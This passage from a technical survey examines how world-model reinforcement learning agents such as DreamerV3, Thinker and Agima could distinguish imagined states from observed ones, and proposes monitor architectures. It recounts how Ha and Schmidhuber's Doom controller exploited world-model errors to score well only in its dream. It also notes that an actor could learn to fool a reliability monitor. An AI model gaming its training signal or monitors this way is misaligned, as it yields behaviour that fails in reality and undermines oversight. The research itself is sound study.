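After 50 million frames of Sokoban, Thinker solved 94.5% of levels, averaged over five runs. The same learning algorithm without the world model solved 56.7%. DRC, which has no learned world model but has a design that suits the puzzle, solved 93%. DreamerV3, MuZero and the imagination-augmented agent each solved at most 45% in the same number of frames. Across 57 Atari games, adding the world model raised the median score from 102% to 261% of the human score.

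These results show that one policy can learn to use real and imagined states together when it has a label, but not how much it relies on the label. The program also chooses the output by step type, so even a policy that ignored the step number would not send an imaginary action to the environment.

### Remembered facts with an age

The labels described so far apply to a whole state or step, so they are too coarse for a scene in which a cup is hidden behind a visible box. *Perception into Imagination* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) instead adds an explicit record of particular things to DreamerV3, using a method called executable perceptual memory. When the agent is actually moving, a detector finds landmarks in the image and writes their positions to the memory. If a landmark goes out of view, the program keeps updating the landmark's direction and distance as the agent moves.

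During a rollout, the program copies the record for the current target and updates the copy using the predicted motion, without new images. The actor, the critic and the reward head all read the updated copy, which contains the target's direction and distance, a flag for whether its position is known, and the time since the agent last saw it.

The age is an unusually specific sign of reliability, because it concerns one object and depends on what the detector found in the image. However, it does not show the source, since it is the same for a target that the agent lost sight of five real steps ago and for one at the end of a five-step rollout that began with the target in view. Age is also only a proxy for accuracy. A cup on a steady belt may still be easy to locate after two seconds, while a cup on a busy table may have been moved after half a second.

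Li and colleagues tested the method in a 3D maze where the agent must return to targets it has seen. After a million steps, its average return was 30.37, against 23.37 when only the actor and critic, not the reward head, could read the updated record. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 3.80 to 10.21, over six training runs. Unmodified DreamerV3 scored 2.90, but that comparison is less fair because the new agent's vision networks were trained separately on labels from the simulator.

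In another comparison, using a second maze, Li and colleagues froze the record at the start of each rollout. The return fell from 18.52 to 3.37 when the reward head could read this outdated record. The record's age was frozen with everything else, so nothing in the record showed that it was out of date.

The maze agent imagines during training, as Dreamer does, but in a related touch experiment the agent imagined when choosing an action. A simulated robot that had lost contact with an object compared 128 possible paths using its remembered position. Over 48 new test worlds, it made 34.80 mm of progress per attempt, against 24.33 mm for a fixed command. Assuming a constant starting position and tracking movement from there worked about as well (35.46 mm), so the benefit may have come from tracking motion rather than remembering the touch.

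### Agents from 2026 that decide how far to imagine

Newer agents use much larger models and can decide how much to imagine. *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) introduces Agima, a 14-billion-parameter model that handles both text and images. Agima proposes an action, generates a picture of the outcome, and continues from that picture as if it were a new observation. Real and imagined pictures enter the model in the same way. Their place in the sequence of text and images distinguishes them, since the program supplies the real ones and the model generates the rest.

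After training on two-box Sokoban puzzles, Agima solved 40% of four-box puzzles while seeing the real board only once every five moves. A version that planned without pictures solved 2%, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not trained on the task, solved 20%. After further training that rewarded only success, Agima learned to picture one plan first and to try another only if it predicted that the first would fail.

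The researchers also replaced Agima's imagined pictures with others while it planned. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved in each case, with real feedback every five actions.

| Pictures in the plan | Sokoban | Pacman | Maze | Pushing a block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agima's own predictions | 40 | 37 | 40 | 18 |
| Blank grey images | 1 | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| The last real image, repeated | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
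| The true outcome of each action | 43 | 81 | 69 | 47 |
| None (separately trained version) | 2 | 1 | 23 | 1 |

Agima uses what its pictures show, but it seems unable to ignore useless ones. A monitor that rejected a grey image might have let the agent fall back on planning without pictures. In the maze, however, Agima did much worse than the version that never had pictures. We can't tell from the other three tasks, because the picture-free version hardly solved any of them. Agima might also have detected that something was wrong without having learned how to respond.

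Two other systems from the same year also vary how far they look ahead. The planner in *ParallelWorld* (2026) decides after each imagined step whether to imagine another, and the program numbers imagined steps separately from real ones. *Imagine-then-Plan* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the length of each rollout to the task and the progress so far, then combines the imagined sequence with the current observation to guide the policy. Deciding when to imagine requires assessing whether more imagining would help, which is different from assessing whether a given state reflects the world.

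### Labels that the program supplies and labels that the agent infers

A supplied label records what the program did, such as which step it was running or which network it called. An inferred label comes from a process that examines the state. Thinker's step number is a supplied label, while Michel's monitor produces an inferred one. The next table scores the agents above against the theory's published conditions. The theory's proponents did not assign these scores.

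| Agent | What marks the source | What reads the mark | Conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Position in the search tree | The search program | 1 |
| TD-MPC2 | Position in a candidate plan | The planning program | 1 |
| Imagination-augmented agent | Which path the information takes | The policy | 1 in part; perhaps 2 in part, for reliability |
| Imagination-based planner | The manager's choice and the step counts | The memory, which informs later choices | 1; 3 in part |
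| Thinker | The step number | The policy, and the program that selects its output | 1; 3 in part |
| Executable perceptual memory | Nothing, although each target has an age | The actor, critic and reward head read the age | 1; 2 and 3 in part, for reliability |
| Agima | Place in the sequence | The same model | 1 |

An agent partly meets the third condition when it has an explicit label that refers to a particular state or object but isn't based on a full assessment of it. No agent meets the fourth, because none passes a monitor's verdict to a general system for belief. Agima comes closest to having such a system because it can reason in words, but it has no monitor's verdict to use in that reasoning.

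The two kinds of label fail in different circumstances. Suppose the cup robot's camera freezes. A supplied label still marks each new state as observed, because the program ran the encoder on schedule. An inferred label could change, because the arm is moving but the image is not. If the camera works but the world model is so good that its imagined states look exactly like observed ones, the supplied label is still correct, while the inferred label is no better than a guess.

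Some labels fall in between, because they depend on the sensor but not on what the image contains. For example, a camera could set a bit whenever it delivers a new frame, and the program could pass that bit to the policy. The bit would reveal a dead camera, but not one that kept sending an old image as new.

An agent that is supplied with a label can still do reality monitoring. People have some information about their own intention to imagine, and on Michel's account the monitor weighs it against other cues. An agent could likewise treat Thinker's step number as one piece of evidence and overrule it when the state looked wrong. None of these agents has a mechanism for this. Such a mechanism would be most useful in the case of the hidden cup, where a record that an image arrived doesn't show how much of the robot's estimate came from that image.

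## Signals inside these agents that could tell imagined from observed

A mechanism that judged for itself whether an agent's states were imagined or observed would need evidence. World-model agents already compute, or could compute with small additions, several quantities that might provide it. Engineers mostly introduced these quantities because an agent that relies too much on its imagined states learns to do things that don't work.

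### Cheating in a dream

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) ran into this problem in *World Models* when they trained a small controller to survive in a room from the video game Doom, where monsters shoot fireballs at the player. They recorded 10,000 attempts by a player that acted at random and trained a world model on the recordings. The controller then practised entirely in imagined rollouts. Its score was the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100. The task counted as solved if the controller averaged above 750 over 100 attempts in the real game.

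Early controllers did well in the dream by moving in ways that stopped the imagined monsters from firing or put out fireballs as they formed. Neither trick works in the real game. The controllers had found errors in the world model, and could find them efficiently because they received the model's entire memory. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's internal state instead of only the screen.

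They made cheating harder by raising the temperature τ, which makes the model's random draws more varied. The table gives the average survival time in the dream and in 100 attempts at the real game.

| Temperature τ | Score in the dream | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
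| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random player | – | 210 ± 108 |

At the lowest temperature, the imagined monsters never fired, whatever the controller did. The controller scored almost perfectly in the dream but slightly worse than a random player in the real game. At τ = 1.15, the dream was harder than the real game, and the controller scored higher in the real game. Raising the temperature further made the dream so hard that the controller learned less from it.

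Labeling states as imagined or observed would not have prevented the cheating, because the program never mistook a rollout for the real game. The controller needed information about reliability, some sign that an imagined room without fireballs was a poor guide to the real one. Raising the temperature doesn't provide that sign, because it makes imagined states more random whether or not they are accurate.

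### Values borrowed from impossible states

Imagined states can also distort an agent's estimates of value. Jafferjee, Imani and colleagues (2020), in *Hallucinating Value*, studied agents that learn from both real and simulated steps. Such an agent estimates Q(s, a), the future reward after taking action a in state s. In the simplest version, it moves the estimate towards

r̂ + γ max Q(ŝ′, a′)

where the model supplies the reward r̂ and the next state ŝ′, and the maximum is over the next actions a′. If ŝ′ is a state that cannot occur, the agent will never visit it, so real experience never corrects its value. That value depends on how the estimates started out and how they generalise, and the update passes it on to a real state. For example, the cup robot's model might predict that the gripper can pass through the side of the box. If the robot happens to give that impossible position a high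 value, it will learn to push against the box.

Jafferjee and colleagues built a grid called Borderworld to test this. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the centre and nothing elsewhere, and the grid is surrounded by a border of unreachable cells. They gave the agent a model whose only error was allowing moves into the border, and they started the value estimates high. Over ten runs, the three algorithms that moved the values of real states towards those of simulated states ended up heading for the border instead of the goal. Two other algorithms used a model that predicts which state could have come before a given one. They changed only the values of simulated states, moving them towards those of real states, and both did better than an agent with no model.

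Borderworld was designed to mislead agents, but the same pattern appeared in three standard tasks where the agent learned its own model. In Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the two backward algorithms reached the best policy after about 5,000 real steps. The agent with no model had not matched them after 20,000, and the three forward-looking or repeatedly iterated algorithms did even worse.

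The danger is not universal. DreamerV3's critic also moves the values of observed states towards what the model imagines next, yet the agent learns well. Its training keeps imagined states close to observed ones and updates the values of imagined states too. In Borderworld, updating the values of imagined states did lower the false values at the border, but too slowly to keep the agent from failing.

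The backward algorithms succeed by treating real and simulated states differently, so they do use information about where each state came from. But their designers fixed the rule in advance, as with Dreamer's schedule, and no part of the agent examines the simulated states.

### Surprise when an image arrives

During training, a Dreamer agent already computes one quantity that depends on the content of its states, the KL divergence between the observed and predicted distributions. Its loss penalises this divergence, which researchers often call surprise. To compute it while acting, the agent would only need to run its dynamics predictor alongside the encoder.

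Suppose one variable in the cup robot's latent state has three values: the cup is behind the box, out on the far side, or gone. The prediction is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). A new image arrives, and the encoder gives (0.05, 0.9, 0.05). The surprise is

0.05 ln(0.05/0.7) + 0.9 ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.1) ≈ 1.19 nats

If the encoder had given the same probabilities as the prediction, the surprise would have been 0.

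However, a surprise of 0 can mean either that the image confirmed a confident prediction or that it showed only the front of the box. A rollout has no image, so there is no second distribution to compare with the prediction, and surprise can't be computed. If a programmer filled the gap by comparing the prediction with itself, the result would be 0, the same as for a perfectly predicted image, so surprise cannot show whether a state was imagined or observed.

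The signal is also an imperfect guide to reliability, because a high value shows that the image conflicts with the memory but not which is wrong. The observed state is right if the cup has come out early, but the prediction may be better if someone has smeared the lens.

Surprise could still reveal some faults that the schedule misses. A frozen camera should cause surprise once the arm moves, because the model predicts that the view will change. Surprise might not reveal that the encoder was receiving decoded frames from a rollout, because those frames show what the model predicted.

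Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, tested surprise as an alarm for lasting changes in an environment. To avoid choosing a threshold by hand, they compare it with two other divergences that they compute by giving DreamerV2 an empty memory, h₀. The detector accepts an image as normal if

KL[q(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|h)] ≤ KL[q(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|h₀)] − KL[q(z|h,x) ‖ q(z|h₀,x)]

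The left side is the surprise. The right side measures how much the image helps determine the state when the agent has no memory. The detector raises an alarm if the left side is greater than the right.

The agents trained in ordinary environments and then ran for 300 episodes in altered ones, without retraining. The new detector's false alarm rate was at most 1% in every unaltered environment. An established detector that uses an ensemble of models had rates of 17% to 43% on four Atari games. When the cars in the game Freeway became invisible, the new detector reacted almost at once. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a random abnormal case above a random normal one, was at least 0.99. With a simulated four-legged robot whose damping had changed, the AUC was only about 0.51, where 0.5 is guessing.

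Some alarms came from gaps in the agent's experience. In one small grid, the agent had always started to the left of a door and had never seen the other side. The detector mistook that view for a change in the world. Its accuracy rose from 0.49 to 0.91 when Zollicoffer and colleagues trained the agent from both sides of the door.

The last term in their formula may be more useful to a reality monitor than surprise. It compares the full observed state with one that the encoder computes from the image alone. While the cup is hidden, the image alone cannot show where it is, so a large difference would suggest that memory supplied part of the state. The term therefore comes close to measuring where the contents of a single observed state came from. However, Zollicoffer and colleagues did not test it for this purpose. It also gives only one number for the whole state, so it could not show that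 the cup was the remembered part.

An agent can also measure how spread out each distribution is, with or without an image. The usual measure is entropy, which is 0 for complete certainty. In the example above, the entropy is about 0.80 nats for the prediction and 0.39 nats after the image, so a monitor might classify the more uncertain state as imagined. This resembles Michel's suggestion that the brain relies on the signal-to-noise ratio. But with a steady belt, the prediction might be (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), which has an entropy of only 0.11 nats. The imagined state would then look more like perception than the observed one did, because entropy measures the model's confidence, which can be high even without an image.

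### Disagreement between models

When an agent has no image to compare against, it can compare the predictions of several models. An engineer might train five dynamics networks on the same recordings, each from different random starting weights. The networks learn to make similar predictions for situations with plenty of recordings, but nothing in training makes them agree elsewhere.

Suppose the networks predict how far along the belt the cup will be in one second. At a familiar belt speed they give 29, 30, 30, 30 and 31 cm. At a speed the robot has never encountered, they give 20, 26, 28, 35 and 41 cm. The average is 30 cm both times, but the standard deviation rises from about 0.6 cm to about 7.3 cm.

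Disagreement between networks is different from the uncertainty in a single network's prediction. If the belt stops at random one time in ten, five well-trained networks will all give a stop a probability of about 10%, so they agree even though the outcome is uncertain. High disagreement indicates that the agent lacks data about a situation, which more experience could remedy.

Agents have used such estimates in opposite ways. Plan2Explore, which Sekar and colleagues built on Dreamer in 2020, rewards the agent for imagined actions whose results its networks disagree about, so that it goes and collects the missing data. Two other methods from 2020 learn only from existing recordings and therefore discourage such actions. MOPO, by Yu and colleagues, replaces the imagined reward r with

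r − λu

where u estimates the model's error and λ sets how cautious the agent is. If u is the standard deviation in the belt example and λ is 0.1, an imagined reward of 1 falls to about 0.94 at the familiar speed and 0.27 at the unfamiliar one. (MOPO usually takes u from the largest uncertainty that any single network in the ensemble expresses.) MOReL, by Kidambi and colleagues, sets a limit on disagreement instead. If an imagined step exceeds the limit, the rollout goes to an artificial halt state with a large penalty.

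The same high disagreement can therefore make an imagined reach attractive to one agent and unattractive to another. Disagreement is only a measurement unless some part of the agent uses it as a judgment.

A program can calculate disagreement for predictions from any state, so the value does not directly show whether the state was observed or imagined. Disagreement may rise during a rollout as the imagined states move away from familiar ones, and a monitor could use that rise as weak evidence of imagination. A rollout of a steady belt would not provide this evidence. Disagreement also does not expose errors that all the networks share. If the arm has never touched the box, all five networks may wrongly predict that the gripper can pass through the box.

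### Checking imagined states for hallucination

Two papers from 2026 look for errors in imagined states without waiting for the real outcome. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a 350-million-parameter model, closely based on Dreamer 4, on 200 simulated control tasks. They then computed three warning signs, none of which needs additional training. The first is the round-trip residual:

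‖ẑ − Encode(Decode(ẑ))‖

The first sign is how much an imagined latent state ẑ changes when the program decodes it into an image and encodes that image again. The second is how much the model's estimate of a clean frame still shifts in the later denoising steps. The third is how much the predicted frame varies when the model starts from different random noise. This third sign resembles ensemble disagreement, but samples from one model also vary when more than one future is possible, as with a belt that may stop.

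Busy scenes raised all three signs, so Hansen and Wang divided each by the typical amount of change between frames. On 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames, each sign then had a correlation of about 0.80 with how badly the rollout went wrong. Errors were concentrated in situations that the training data rarely covered. Hansen and Wang also used the round-trip residual to choose what data to collect next, much as Plan2Explore uses disagreement. On ten unfamiliar tasks, the average score on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.276 before any new data, 0.325 with 50 trajectories per task collected this way, and 0.362 with the same amount of data from human players. These scores come from only three test episodes per task.

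One type of error can occur before the model has imagined anything. Given an image of an unfamiliar maze, the encoder and decoder might reproduce the agent and the goal in the right places but add the walls of a different maze from the training data. Because the agent computed this state from a current image, a monitor that checked only whether a state was observed or imagined would accept it despite the wrong walls.

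*MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast et al., 2026) trains a separate network to check a world model's predictions. The network trains only on real transitions. Training adds noise to the real next state, and the network learns which way to move the noisy state to make it more like a real one, given the previous state. When the trained network is applied to a world model's prediction, it produces a correction for each patch of the image. A large correction means the patch is far from anything that could have come next.

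Alrasheed and colleagues tested the method on two simulated navigation tasks, with predictions split into a more accurate and a less accurate half. The AUC for telling the halves apart was 0.80 on one task and 0.69 on the other. On the second task, the network was better at finding the wrong parts of a prediction, scoring 0.87 on a measure for which random choice gives 0.50. Locating errors this way would help with the hidden cup, since a monitor could mark the cup as doubtful and still accept the box. They also mention C3, an earlier method for video models, which likewise estimates confidence patch by patch but needs labelled errors to learn from.

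The network assesses whether a state could have followed the previous one, which is a lower standard than whether it reflects the world now. It might flag an imagined cup that jumps through the box, but it would probably not flag one that comes out on time when the real belt has stopped, because both outcomes are possible. When they try to correct errors, Alrasheed and colleagues acknowledge that no corrector can distinguish a possible but wrong future from the true one. They also checked whether each prediction was consistent with the action taken, but this did no better than chance because the world model had used the action to make the prediction.

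The network scored even the world model's correct predictions as slightly abnormal, so Alrasheed and colleagues adjust for the typical score of a correct prediction before looking for errors. This adjustment removes a difference that would be useful to a source monitor. The difference suggests that an accurate imagined state can still carry some trace of having been imagined. Because they were looking for mistakes, they do not report how well that trace would separate imagined states from observed ones.

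### Classifiers for real and generated sequences

A more direct way to look for such a trace is to train a discriminator on examples of both kinds. *Professor Forcing* (Lamb, Goyal and colleagues, 2016) did this with recurrent networks that generate text, sound, handwriting and images. Such a network usually learns from real sequences but has to continue from its own output when it generates new ones, so it can behave differently in the two modes. The discriminator learns to tell the modes apart, while the network learns to make them indistinguishable. Lamb and colleagues found that this training made the network's internal activity more alike in the two modes and improved its predictions of unseen text.

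The discriminator's task is very close to source monitoring, because it must classify activity as driven by outside data or by the network's own output. But training uses these classifications to remove the differences they depend on. If training succeeded completely, the discriminator would perform at chance. Dreamer's KL loss has a similar effect without a discriminator.

In *Discriminator Augmented Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Haghgoo, Zhou and colleagues (2021) keep the evidence and use it for planning. Their discriminator receives a state, an action and the next state, and estimates the probability D that the transition came from the real environment. The planner then gives the transition the weight

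w = D / (1 − D)

A transition with D = 0.5 has a weight of 1, and one with D = 0.2 has a weight of 0.25. The planner multiplies these weights along a rollout, so one implausible step reduces the influence of every reward after it.

Haghgoo and colleagues tested this on two simulated driving tasks. On an icy road, a car that goes too fast may swerve off to either side. At an intersection, an oncoming car turns left or right with equal probability. A model that can represent only one cluster of outcomes puts much of its probability on positions where the other car never goes, and the discriminator learned to give those predictions less weight. The table shows average returns over three runs for models limited to one cluster of outcomes and models that can represent several. For the last row, the researchers also trained the model to focus on transitions from successful attempts.

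| Planner | Icy road, one cluster | Icy road, several | Intersection, one cluster | Intersection, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discriminator | 0.71 | 5.34 | 62.67 | 29.58 |
| Discriminator | 4.88 | 3.30 | 87.79 | 60.18 |
| Discriminator and adjusted model | 2.32 | 7.94 | 46.76 | 97.72 |

Adding the discriminator alone helped in three of the four comparisons. The sizes of the gains are uncertain because there were only three runs, and the results varied a lot between runs in some settings.

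Other methods weight experience for training rather than for planning. In *Discriminator-Guided Model-Based Offline Imitation Learning* (2022), a policy learns more from imagined samples that a discriminator rates as credible. The method also gives less weight to recorded expert examples with low scores, so a noisy real example can get less weight than a credible imagined one. *Learning to Reweight Imaginary Transitions for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a network that learns to give low weights to imagined transitions that would harm training. Its weights measure how useful a transition is for learning, which may differ from how accurate it is.

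A discriminator learns from labels that mark transitions as real or imagined, but the planner uses its output to measure reliability. Haghgoo and colleagues note that if the world model were correct, real and imagined transitions would be indistinguishable and the weights would all be close to 1. Those weights would suit a planner, which should rely on accurate predictions, but the discriminator would fail as a source monitor because the imagined cup would get the same score as the real one.

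### Source, reliability and the second condition

The table judges the main signals against the theory's second condition, which covers both source and reliability. These judgments are not the theorists' own.

| Signal | Can the agent compute it in a rollout? | Does it track source? | Does it track reliability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | No | No | Partly: it shows a conflict between image and memory |
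| Entropy | Yes | Weakly | Partly: it shows the model's own confidence |
| Ensemble disagreement | Yes | Weakly | Yes, except for shared errors |
| Hansen and Wang's warning signs | Yes | Not tested | Yes, in simulated tasks |
| MEND's network | Yes | Perhaps, before the adjustment | Yes, for impossible states |
| Discriminator | Yes | Yes, while the model makes recognisable errors | Yes, for the same errors |

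Read literally, HOT-2 concerns only reliability. A mechanism that used disagreement, the 2026 methods or a discriminator could plausibly meet that standard if it also assessed the observed states that guide the agent's actions. Surprise would be a weaker basis because it does not show whether the perception or the prediction is wrong.

If the mechanism must also identify whether a signal was imagined or observed, as Michel's account requires, only the discriminator has a clear case for meeting this requirement, and that case weakens as the world model improves. An agent could meet the condition early in training and stop meeting it once its imagination became accurate enough. People can also use other cues, such as whether they meant to imagine something, but a discriminator that receives only a state, an action and the next state has no such cue.

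## Architectural changes that would meet the theory's conditions

World-model agents can compute several signals about the source or reliability of their states, but none of the agents examined so far uses such a signal to judge which of its states to believe. In 2023, Butlin and colleagues knew of no attempt to build the mechanism that perceptual reality monitoring theory describes, though they thought standard machine-learning methods would suffice for most of it. To build it, an engineer could start with DreamerV3 in the cup robot and change one thing at a time.

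### Separating the cup from the box

DreamerV3 already meets the shared-medium condition, but the same numbers encode both a visible box and a hidden cup, so a monitor could not assess the two separately. An engineer could divide the latent state into slots, one per object, and divide each slot into features such as position and appearance. The encoder would fill in the features visible in the current image, and the dynamics predictor would fill in the rest.

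Some video models already use slots. *iSEE* (2026) points out that a hidden object's slot can switch to a visible patch of the scene. Its model estimates how much evidence the image holds for each object and pauses the slot's update while the object is out of sight. It also represents appearance separately from position, since a hidden object still looks the same but may move. Another component tracks the hidden position and is trained on the moments when objects reappear. The model's training needs no labels. In the cup robot, such a model would keep the cup's colour as the camera last recorded it while the predicted position moved along the belt. *Learning Object Permanence from Videos via Latent Imaginations* (2023) describes an earlier model that keeps clear representations of hidden objects even when the objects fail to reappear on time.

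A large video model won't necessarily keep representing an object after it disappears without help. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (2026) tested V-JEPA 2, a model that predicts the hidden parts of a video in latent form. One step after an object disappeared, the predictor in one size of the model gave a probability of 0.92 that it was still there. About a quarter of a second later, the probability was 0.00, and the other two sizes also fell below chance (0.5). The encoder still carried the information, so the predictor failed to use it. The test used rendered scenes and left out the version that takes actions into account, which might do better.

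Slots would also let the robot imagine while it acts. Suppose its planner tests a reach in which someone has put a bowl beside the box. The program could write the imagined bowl to a spare slot, alongside the real box, so that the simulation uses the actual scene. But the arm might then swerve around a bowl that isn't there, a problem that Dreamer's schedule avoids.

### A second network that reads the features

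The second condition requires a mechanism that assesses these features. Butlin and colleagues propose running a series of second-order networks alongside the perceptual network. Each one takes the activity of a single layer as input and outputs a single probability that the layer's representation is accurate. With only one probability per layer, the cup and the box would get the same assessment, so the robot needs a network that assesses each feature separately.

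The monitor probably also needs two numbers per feature, one for confidence that the feature is there and one for whether the agent seems to see it. *The Generative Adversarial Brain* (Gershman, 2019) describes someone looking at bathroom wallpaper, who may be certain that it continues behind their head but doesn't experience seeing it there. They do experience seeing it in detail at the edge of their vision, where the eyes supply little detail. So confidence that something is there is different from seeming to see it. The hidden cup is like the wallpaper behind the head, and a monitor with a single output could not represent its position as both well known and unseen.

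The table shows what a monitor with two outputs might produce while the cup is hidden. The numbers are invented.

| Feature | What filled it in | Probability of an external source | Probability of being accurate now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the box | Camera | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Colour of the cup | Memory | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Position of the cup | Prediction | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Position of the bowl | Planner | 0.02 | 0.03 |

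Researchers have not settled whether the brain has a separate signal for source. In *How does your brain know what's real?*, Ekhlasi, Olsson and colleagues (2026) analysed scans of people who saw and imagined objects, looking for regions whose activity differs between seeing and imagining regardless of the object. They found candidates in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, the dorsal parietal cortex and the left ventral occipital cortex. They present these as a basis for testing the rival theories, but have not yet shown that the signal is independent of vividness. If the brain uses vividness alone to tell perception from imagination, a machine modelled on it would need only a single value for vividness, without a separate source signal.

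The monitor could learn from images that the program has partly covered. The dynamics predictor would fill in the features that depended on the covered part, and the program would compare them with what the encoder computes from the whole image. This would provide labels for both of the monitor's outputs, since the program would record which features it had cut off from the camera and measure how wrong the predicted ones were. Because the encoder's output serves as the correct answer, the monitor would not learn to catch the encoder's own mistakes. For those, Butlin and colleagues suggest checking one sense against another, or moving and seeing whether the percept changes as it should. For example, the robot could touch the cup to check what the encoder computed from the image.

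Butlin and colleagues also suggest a method for when no such check is available. The second-order network tries to predict upcoming states and assigns a lower probability of accuracy to those it predicts badly, because a falling ball, for example, is easier to predict than a hallucination produced by random noise. In a Dreamer agent, this method could favor imagined states over perceived ones, since the imagined states come from a network trained to make them predictable, while camera input can be unexpected. If someone snatched the cup away, the monitor would rate the empty belt as less likely to be real than an imagined cup moving steadily along it. Butlin and colleagues say only that external signals are "sometimes" more predictable, and a world-model agent may be the main exception.

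### Verdicts with an address

The third condition is that a verdict must refer to the feature it judges. A program can meet this condition with a record containing a slot number, the name of a feature, a time and the monitor's two numbers. For the hidden cup, the record might read "slot 2, position, step 340: external 0.10, accurate 0.80". It works like Michel's pointer because it doesn't contain the position itself, which the belief system can look up in slot 2.

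Such a record is useless if the slot's contents have changed identity. Suppose slot 2 switches from the cup to a visible patch of belt, the fault that *iSEE* was designed to prevent. The monitor would correctly report that the slot's contents come from the camera, and the belief system would record this as a sighting of the cup. The recorded time keeps the belief system from treating a planner's forecast as the cup's present position.

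A simpler design would append the monitor's two numbers to each feature and let the actor learn how to use them, but the actor might learn to treat them as further facts about the scene. For example, a low number usually means that something is behind the box, so the actor could come to use it as a sign for "behind the box". Whether the monitor's numbers are about the feature values or about the scene depends largely on how the rest of the agent uses them.

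### Letting the verdict govern action, learning and memory

The fourth condition requires a general system for belief and action that is strongly disposed to follow the monitor's verdicts. The gate that applies these verdicts has to depend on what the agent will use a feature for. If it blocked everything the monitor classes as imagined, Dreamer would lose most of what it learns from, because it learns to act almost entirely from imagined states.

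| Use | What the gate should check | In the cup robot |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the arm now | Accuracy about the present | The arm waits where the hidden cup should come out, and ignores the bowl |
| Learning values | Whether the imagined step could really happen | A plausible imagined catch counts, but a gripper that passes through the box does not |
| Recording what happened | Source | An imagined catch never enters the record of rewards received |
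| Believing that it sees the cup | Source and accuracy | The belief forms only when the cup is in view |

Gershman predicts that people with an impaired monitor will learn distorted models of the world because they treat what they imagined as real data, and he suggests testing this in patients with schizophrenia or prefrontal damage. DreamerV3 avoids this problem because its replay buffer stores camera images. An agent that stored the contents of its slots instead could end up training its world model on its own imaginings, which is a reason to include the gate on memory.

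For belief and action, Butlin and colleagues propose a small change to the transformer. A transformer compares a query, which expresses what the network is looking for, with a key for each item, and gives more weight to items that match. They suggest multiplying each match by the item's "real" tag. It makes a difference where the multiplication happens, because the transformer converts matches to weights by exponentiation, and a match of 0 still gets a weight of exp(0) = 1 before the program rescales the weights to sum to 1. A tag of 0 applied before that conversion would therefore not exclude an imagined cup. It would even promote one whose match was negative. The tag should multiply the finished weight:

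w_i = t_i · exp(q · k_i) / Σ_j exp(q · k_j)

Here q is the query, k_i is the key of item i, and t_i is its tag. Suppose a seen cup and an imagined cup match the query equally well, so each starts with a weight of 0.5. With tags of 0.9 and 0.1, the weights become 0.45 and 0.05. The program must not rescale these weights again to sum to 1, because if both cups were imagined and had tags of 0.1, rescaling would return both weights to 0.5 and cancel the effect of the tags.

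In this scheme, the higher-level network receives the tags but can't change them. Butlin and colleagues use this restriction to explain why someone who knows that a phantom pain has no physical cause still feels it. To maintain the restriction during training, the engineer would need a stop-gradient between the actor and the monitor. Otherwise, training could raise the tags of imagined cups only because higher tags led to higher predicted rewards.

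A stop-gradient would not block every way for the actor to exploit the monitor. Ha and Schmidhuber's controller exploited errors in its dream only by choosing its movements, and an actor could likewise learn to seek out imagined situations that the monitor wrongly classifies as accurate. Retraining the monitor on fresh experience from the current policy should reduce this. The robot should still be able to change a tag by getting better evidence, for instance by moving the camera to look behind the box. Michel speculates that the brain's monitor may also determine when to stop gathering evidence, and an intermediate output from the robot's monitor could prompt another look.

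This attention scheme provides the strong disposition but not the general belief system, as Butlin and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that reasoning about means and ends may be general enough. A stricter design would have a reasoner that can also accept what the technician says. If told that the camera is stuck, the reasoner could conclude that there is no cup and keep the arm still. The gate would still present the cup as real at every step, and the robot would have to override that signal each time.

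### Work that the program could do itself

An engineer could reasonably object that the program that fills in a slot can record which network it called as the source label, with very little extra computation, and that a learned monitor would infer the same label less accurately.

The learned monitor is useful only where the program's label is missing or does not settle the matter, as with the hidden cup, a frozen camera, or decoded frames that reach the encoder by mistake. To catch the last two, the monitor would need to train on examples of them, which an engineer can produce by replaying old frames and by passing generated frames through the encoder. The monitor could also take the label as an input, provided it can overrule it.

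Kawato and Cortese object to modelling the brain's monitor on a discriminator because a discriminator learns from examples already labelled as real or false. In a brain, they argue, this labelling would require a homunculus, a little observer inside the head who already knows the answer. In Dreamer, the program can supply the labels, so the objection has less force for machines. Their alternative is still of interest when labels are missing.

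Kawato and Cortese (2021), in *From internal models toward metacognitive AI*, describe a brain made up of many modules, for different senses and levels of detail. In a perceptual module, one model infers what is in the world from the senses and another predicts the same thing from the top down. The module's error combines the mismatch between the two with δ, the error in the reward it predicted:

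e² = ‖x − x̂‖² + w δ²

A network in the prefrontal cortex compares the modules and gives each one a responsibility signal λ. At the lower levels this is simply

λ_i = exp(−e_i² / σ²) / Σ_j exp(−e_j² / σ²)

At higher levels, the network also multiplies by a learned prior. Modules with high responsibility guide perception and action and do most of the learning. A person is conscious of what a module represents when that module clearly dominates, that is, when the entropy of the responsibility signals, S = −Σ λ_i ln λ_i, is low. For three modules, the entropy is about 0.39 when the signals are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, and about 1.10 when they are equal.

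Some of the evidence for the model comes from an experiment in which people had to choose actions according to their own brain activity, without knowing which activity mattered. They learned to do so within several hundred trials, and those who were better at judging their own accuracy in a visual task learned better. This supports a link between self-assessment and learning, but it is weaker evidence about consciousness, because the participants stayed unaware of the brain states they were using.

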